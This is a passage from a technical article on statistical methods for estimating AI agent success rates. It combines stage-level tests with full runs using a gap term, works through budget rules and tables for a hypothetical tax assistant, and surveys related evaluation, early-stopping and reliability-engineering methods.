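With P = 0.787, a success rate of 0.60 could come from a = 0.25 and b = 0.05, or from a = 0.30 and b = 0.23. The totals can't distinguish these pairs, but graded logs can, because they show how often runs recover from a mistake. Lin and colleagues tested agents on simulated household chores. When the first error came early in an episode, the Qwen-based agent still succeeded 2.9% of the time and the Llama-based agent 5.6%. In those conditions b would be small, but the filing system's b could be quite different.

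A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution with a chosen amount of dependence. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) applies copulas to a problem much like that of stage scores in a pipeline. A safety system has one failure probability in normal operation and another during an accident. The two differ because the accident affects the equipment, but they are almost certainly correlated, since the equipment is the same. A joint prior over both probabilities lets results under one condition inform the estimate for the other.

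The tax assistant's computation stage likewise has one success rate on the tester's lists and another on the model's extractions. A separate gap for that stage already links the two. If the logit of the tested rate has a prior standard deviation of 1 and the gap has τ = 0.5, the logits of the two rates have a correlation of 0.89. A copula is useful when the analyst wants to keep a particular prior for each rate, such as a beta distribution, or expects the link to be stronger for low rates than for high ones.

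Copulas used this way represent dependence between parameters, not between outcomes. *Copula-Based Bayesian Reliability Analysis* (2021), for example, models a machine with a backup and uses a copula to link beliefs about how often the main unit fails with beliefs about how often the backup fails when needed. The backup's failure probability is already conditional on the main unit's failure, so it includes any tendency of the two to fail together. The copula only determines how much evidence about one quantity should change the estimate of the other.

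For a team with stage scores and a few ungraded full runs, the single gap term is the most practical choice because it can move the estimate either way and doesn't require a diagnosis. Once the team has graded logs, an almost-series model or a gap term for each stage makes better use of them. If the stage tests share their folders, the team can add a random effect for each task to either model.

### The nearest models in AI evaluation

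As of early December 2026, no published AI evaluation appears to have used a two-level model that combines stage tests with full runs and estimates the gap between them, although such a model may exist under another name. Several evaluations include parts of one.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, model repeated full runs of an agent on many tasks. They don't include stage tests, but their formula helps to decide how much weight full runs deserve. If the team tries M tasks N times each, the variance of the average pass rate is

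(variance of the true success rate between tasks + average variance within a task/N)/M.

More attempts at the same tasks reduce only the second term. Suppose the tax assistant's average success rate is 0.60 and its success rate varies across folders with a standard deviation of 0.3. Twenty runs on different folders give a standard error of 0.11. Four runs on each of five folders give a standard error of 0.16, about the same as nine runs on different folders. An analyst who treats those 20 results as independent would give the full runs more than twice the weight they should have when correcting the stage-based estimate.

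*CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) uses a related statistical model to find which component of a pipeline most affects the quality of its answers. The software runs the pipeline with different combinations of models, prompts and retrievers, then estimates how much of the variation in quality comes from each choice and from interactions between choices. Only the pipeline's answers are rated, so there is no separate stage-based prediction to correct.

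*Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) reports both stage-level and full-run results for agents that carry out security tasks. In one task, Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed poor at reusing information it had found earlier, but the intermediate results showed that it mostly failed before it had anything to reuse. The paper treats the two kinds of result as answers to different questions, which is sensible for diagnosis but produces no combined estimate.

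Lin and colleagues come closer to a correction by learning a rule for combining their models' stated confidences. The rule removed most of the error that came from multiplying those confidences, even though it ignored dependence between steps. However, its inputs were the models' stated confidence in their own answers, not stage-test results.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use only stage tests. They calculate how many failed attempts at separate milestones would show that an agent is unlikely to complete a whole dangerous task. With four milestones and ten failures at each, they can say with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task over as many as 169 attempts, if each failure sends it back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support this bound for only 10 attempts.

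Both bounds assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone during a real attempt than in its separate test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and state that the tests don't check it. In a model with a gap for each milestone, it would mean that no gap is positive. A few full runs could expose only a large violation. If an agent failed all of 20 full runs, that would rule out only success rates above about 14%, which is far above the 1% limit that the milestone tests are supposed to establish.

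## Choosing between more stage tests and more full runs

If the product rule is certain, the tax assistant's 600 stage tests provide as much information as 216 full runs, and each further stage test adds to that number. Once the model includes a gap term, there is a limit to how many full runs the stage tests can replace, however many the team adds.

On the logit scale, the stage tests predict the full-run success rate R with a variance of v + τ², where v is the random error in the stage scores (0.028 for the tax assistant) and τ is the typical size of the gap. More stage tests reduce only v. N full runs measure the same logit with a variance of 1/(N × R(1 − R)). Setting the two variances equal gives the number of equivalent full runs:

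N = 1/[R(1 − R)(v + τ²)].

At the predicted rate of 0.787, R(1 − R) is 0.168, and the stage tests have the following value in full runs:

| Stage tests, split equally | τ = 0 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 22 | 18 | 11 | 5 |
| 150 | 54 | 35 | 17 | 5 |
| 600 | 216 | 66 | 21 | 6 |
| 6,000 | 2,160 | 91 | 24 | 6 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 95 | 24 | 6 |

With τ = 0.5, the first 60 stage tests provide nearly half of the information that stage tests can ever provide. Going from 600 to 6,000 stage tests adds about as much information as two full runs. The ceiling also depends on the success rate. If the true rate is 0.60, each full run carries more information on the logit scale, so unlimited stage tests provide only as much as 17 full runs.

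The only way to raise the ceiling is to reduce τ. Stage tests that use logged inputs should leave a smaller gap, and records from similar systems can show how large gaps usually are. The five earlier pipelines suggested a τ of about 0.3, which would raise the ceiling from 24 to 66 if the team also knew the average gap exactly.

### A rule for spending the budget

Suppose a full run costs c times as much as a stage test. Precision, meaning one over the variance, adds up across independent sources. If the team buys S stage tests, split equally between the three stages, and N full runs, the total precision is

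1/(τ² + 16.5/S) + 0.168 × N.

The 0.168 is again P(1 − P), where P is the product of the stage rates pᵢ. The 16.5 is the number of stages times the sum of (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ over all stages, divided by (1 − P)². Another team can use its own rough guesses for the stage rates in these formulas.

One more stage test adds 16.5/(16.5 + τ²S)² to the precision. The same money spent on full runs adds 0.168/c. The two are equal when

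S = (9.9√c − 16.5)/τ².

The team should buy stage tests until it has S of them and spend everything else on full runs. S doesn't depend on the budget, so a team with more money should spend the extra on full runs. If c is below about 2.8, the formula gives a negative number and the team should buy only full runs. If τ is zero and c is above 2.8, the team should buy only stage tests.

For example, a stage test might cost 10 cents and a full run $5, mostly for an accountant's time. Then c = 50, and with τ = 0.5 the rule gives about 210 stage tests. The table compares five ways to spend $160, the cost of the tax assistant's 600 stage tests and 20 full runs at these prices. The last three columns show how many full runs each plan is worth in total.

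| Plan | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 stage tests | 577 | 23 | 6 |
| 600 stage tests and 20 full runs | 236 | 41 | 26 |
| 200 stage tests and 28 full runs | 100 | 46 | 34 |
| 50 stage tests and 31 full runs | 49 | 41 | 35 |
| 32 full runs | 32 | 32 | 32 |

A rough guess at τ is enough to choose a sensible plan. The plan with 200 stage tests is the best of the five at τ = 0.5 and nearly the best at τ = 1. At τ = 0.5 it is only slightly better than the original plan, with a 95% interval that would extend about 11.9 percentage points either way instead of 12.5. The serious mistake is to use the whole budget on stage tests because the product rule seems safe.

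The tax assistant already has its 600 stage tests. Spending on more stage tests is better than spending on full runs only if a full run costs more than about 280 times as much as a stage test at τ = 0.5, or about 30 times as much at τ = 0.25. Moving tests between stages makes little difference here. The best split gives somewhat more tests to computation, the weakest stage, but reduces the sampling variance by only 2%.

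The rule is meant only for estimating the success rate of the whole system. A team that wants to know which stage to repair may need more stage tests than the rule recommends. The rule also assumes that every full run uses a different folder.

### Simulating tests before paying for them

The formula relies on a normal approximation and a single value of τ. For systems with backup components, several test prices or very little data, reliability engineers simulate the tests instead. Wilson and colleagues describe the method:

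1. Draw a set of success rates from the current posterior and treat them as the truth.
2. Simulate the results that a proposed set of tests would produce at those rates.
3. Add the simulated results to the real data, update the model, and record the width of the 90% credible interval for the system's success rate.
4. Repeat this many times and score the plan by the 90th percentile of the widths.

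Because the score uses the 90th percentile, a plan scores well only if it works even when the results happen to be uninformative. A team could run the same simulation for the tax assistant with a prior on τ, so that the plan accounts for uncertainty about the gap.

There are usually too many possible plans to score them all. *A Fully Bayesian Approach for Combining Multilevel Failure Information* (Hamada, Martz and colleagues, 2003) uses a genetic algorithm to search for the best one, which starts with random plans that fit the budget, mixes and alters them, and keeps the highest-scoring ones for the next round.

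Before turning to planning, Graves and Hamada (2009) reanalysed two real systems in *A Demonstration of Modern Bayesian Methods for Assessing System Reliability*. The first was a heat-seeking missile with five subsystems in series. Experts had rated the whole missile as less reliable than the evidence about its parts implied. The model accounted for the difference mostly by lowering the estimate for one subsystem, in particular for the component with the least information. A planner who relied on this posterior would tend to order more tests of that component, even if the experts had just been too pessimistic. Graves and Hamada recommend reviewing the basis for the low rating. The second system was a nuclear reactor's coolant injection system, for which their estimates were similar to the approximate ones Martz and Waller published in 1990, though somewhat lower.

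Graves and Hamada's planning example is an invented system with two subsystems, one with two components that back each other up and one with three components that must all work. From the existing data, the 90% interval for the system's success rate was 0.697 to 0.861, a width of 0.164, and the budget for new tests was $1,000. The best of the 2,020 plans scored in their search included no full-system tests. It put the whole budget into the subsystem without a backup, with 175 tests of that subsystem and 473 of its components, and scored 0.073. When they replaced the 175 subsystem tests with component tests at the same total cost, the score improved to 0.071, so the search had come close to the best plan without finding it.

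This plan assumes that the system's structure is certain, as in the τ = 0 column above. Wilson and colleagues had reached the opposite result in 2006, using a bias term of the same form as the gap term. In their example, two components in series had passed 5 of 5 and 9 of 10 tests, and the whole system had passed 2 of 2. A system test cost 30 times as much as a component test. With a budget equal to 2,500 component tests, the best plan they found had 83 system tests and 10 component tests, which narrowed the interval from 0.413 to 0.160.

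This is because they knew very little about the bias. Its 90% interval ran from −1.56 to 2.75, which corresponds to a τ of about 1.3, so even unlimited component tests would have been worth only about five system tests. Wilson and colleagues find that, without the bias term, the best plan has only component tests whenever a system test costs at least as much as one test of each component.

### Planning for a fixed model error

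Maranzano and Spall allow for error in the product rule without putting a prior on it. The planner assumes a maximum error and looks for the cheapest plan that keeps the mean squared error (the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias) below a target. An error in the product rule biases the estimate by its full amount when the plan has only subsystem tests, and not at all when it has only full-system tests.

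They apply this to the aircraft and its missile connection, with nine subsystems and a predicted success rate of 0.907. The assumed error is five percentage points, and a set of nine subsystem tests, one for each subsystem, costs a quarter as much as a full-system test. Four plans meet the same target:

| Full-system tests | Sets of subsystem tests | Cost compared with full-system tests only |
|---|---|---|
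| 29 | 0 | same |
| 24 | 15 | 4.3% lower |
| 22 | 21 | 6.0% lower |
| 17 | 50 | 1.7% higher |

Allowing for a five-point error in the product rule reduces the possible saving from about 76% to 6%, even though the subsystem tests are cheap. The 76% figure assumes that the rule is exactly right, in which case the variance formula for the series model implies that 28 sets of subsystem tests would meet the target with no full-system tests.

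The planner still has to guess the size of the error, and the plan's safety depends on how good that guess is. When several plans cost the same, Maranzano and Spall recommend the one with the most full-system tests.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

A team can also try to do fewer full runs by ending an evaluation early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. It updates a hierarchical Bayesian model as results arrive and stops testing an item, or a whole group of items, once the credible interval is narrower than a chosen width or has almost stopped shrinking.

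Pilditch tried the program in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten attempts per item. Every evaluation ran to the end while the program recorded when it would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and between 59% and 84% in the settings with pass-or-fail scores. On average, stopping early would have changed the score by 0.0003, with a 97% interval of −0.002 to 0.003.

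These savings come from evaluations with about 2,000 planned attempts and a target width of five percentage points. Twenty full runs of the tax assistant leave an interval 40 points wide, so its evaluation would never reach that target. The method is more useful for systems that are cheap to run and that a team would otherwise test thousands of times.

Stopping early doesn't in itself bias a Bayesian estimate with a fixed prior, because the likelihood of the observed passes and failures doesn't depend on why the team stopped. But the order of the tasks can cause bias. If the simple folders come first, an early stop makes the assistant look too reliable, and the testing framework that optstop works with doesn't shuffle tasks by default. An early stop can also miss rare successes, so optstop requires a much narrower interval when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

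The reported interval may also be too narrow. In Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. Converting such an interval into a variance for the combined estimate would give the full runs roughly twice the weight they should have. It is safer to enter each folder's passes and failures directly in the joint model, with a random effect for each folder.

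### Choosing which task to run next

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing which task to run next, rather than when to stop. The method uses a separate beta distribution for the system's success rate on each task. The goal is to estimate how many tasks have a success rate above a threshold, such as 0.9. Before each run, the method calculates which task is expected to reduce the uncertainty in that count the most.

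Compared with running all tasks equally often, the method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on two agent benchmarks, ALFWorld (15 household tasks) and GAIA (27 research questions). On JailbreakBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, it saved no runs at a threshold of 0.95 because the model refused nearly every request almost every time.

The savings measure how quickly the method approaches the estimate that all the stored runs would give. By this measure, with a budget of ten runs per task, equal testing had 3.0 times the new method's error on ALFWorld and 3.4 times on GAIA. When Kher and colleagues instead counted the tasks whose observed pass rate exceeded the threshold, the ratios fell to 1.02 and 1.11. They point out that this count is noisy because each task has only 20 stored runs, but the smaller ratios make the practical advantage less certain.

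The main danger for a combined estimate is that the method runs some tasks much more often than others. Suppose the tax assistant succeeds 95% of the time on half of its folders and 25% of the time on the rest, so its average success rate is 0.60. A few failures are enough to show that a hard folder is below a threshold of 0.9, so the method uses most of its runs on the easy folders. If the easy folders get 80 of 100 runs, the assistant passes 81 in total. An analyst who entered 81 passes in 100 runs would conclude that the product rule's estimate of 0.787 was about right, even though the actual average is 0.60.

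Averaging the folders' separate success rates with equal weights removes this bias, but the method can still leave tasks untested when the budget is small. With a budget of one run per task, it had tried only about two-thirds of the tasks on both agent benchmarks, so its estimates for the rest came entirely from a prior with a mean of 0.5. A team with 20 full runs that wants the average success rate should run 20 different folders, chosen at random.

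### Ending a run before it finishes

*EarlyEval*, by Shi and colleagues, shortens individual runs. It trains two classifiers on finished runs by other agents on the same benchmark, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. The classifiers use signs such as repeated actions, error messages and test results. When either classifier's confidence is high enough, the program ends the run and records the predicted result.

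Shi and colleagues tested this on more than 21,000 recorded runs, always using the classifiers to predict the results of an agent that was not in their training data. At the recommended settings, it cut the agents' steps by 13% to 26%, and 89% to 97% of the predictions were right. The average pass rate rose by 0.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and fell by 0.9 points on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. On TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, it fell by 0.9 or 2.0 points, depending on which related agents the researchers left out of the training data.

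The design partly explains the direction of these shifts. For the pass rates on Toolathlon and TerminalBench, Shi and colleagues used only the classifier that predicts failure. Its mistakes can only turn successes into failures, so it can only lower the pass rate. In a combined estimate, this would look like a negative gap between stage tests and full runs. Unlike random error, the gap would not shrink with more runs.

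Under the budget rule, making full runs 26% cheaper in the example with c = 50 and τ = 0.5 would allow about 38 full runs instead of 28. This would narrow the 95% interval from about ±12 percentage points to ±11. A bias of one or two points would cancel part of that improvement. Shi and colleagues recommend the method for comparing versions during development and say that final scores still need complete runs.

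It also needs many finished runs for training, which a new system like the tax assistant doesn't have. A team with enough old runs could check for bias by letting a random sample of the stopped runs finish. If the program stops 35% of runs and one of 20 sampled runs turns out to succeed, the correction is 0.35 × 0.05, or about 1.8 points. But its standard error is about 1.7 points, so the team would need a much larger sample to measure the bias well.
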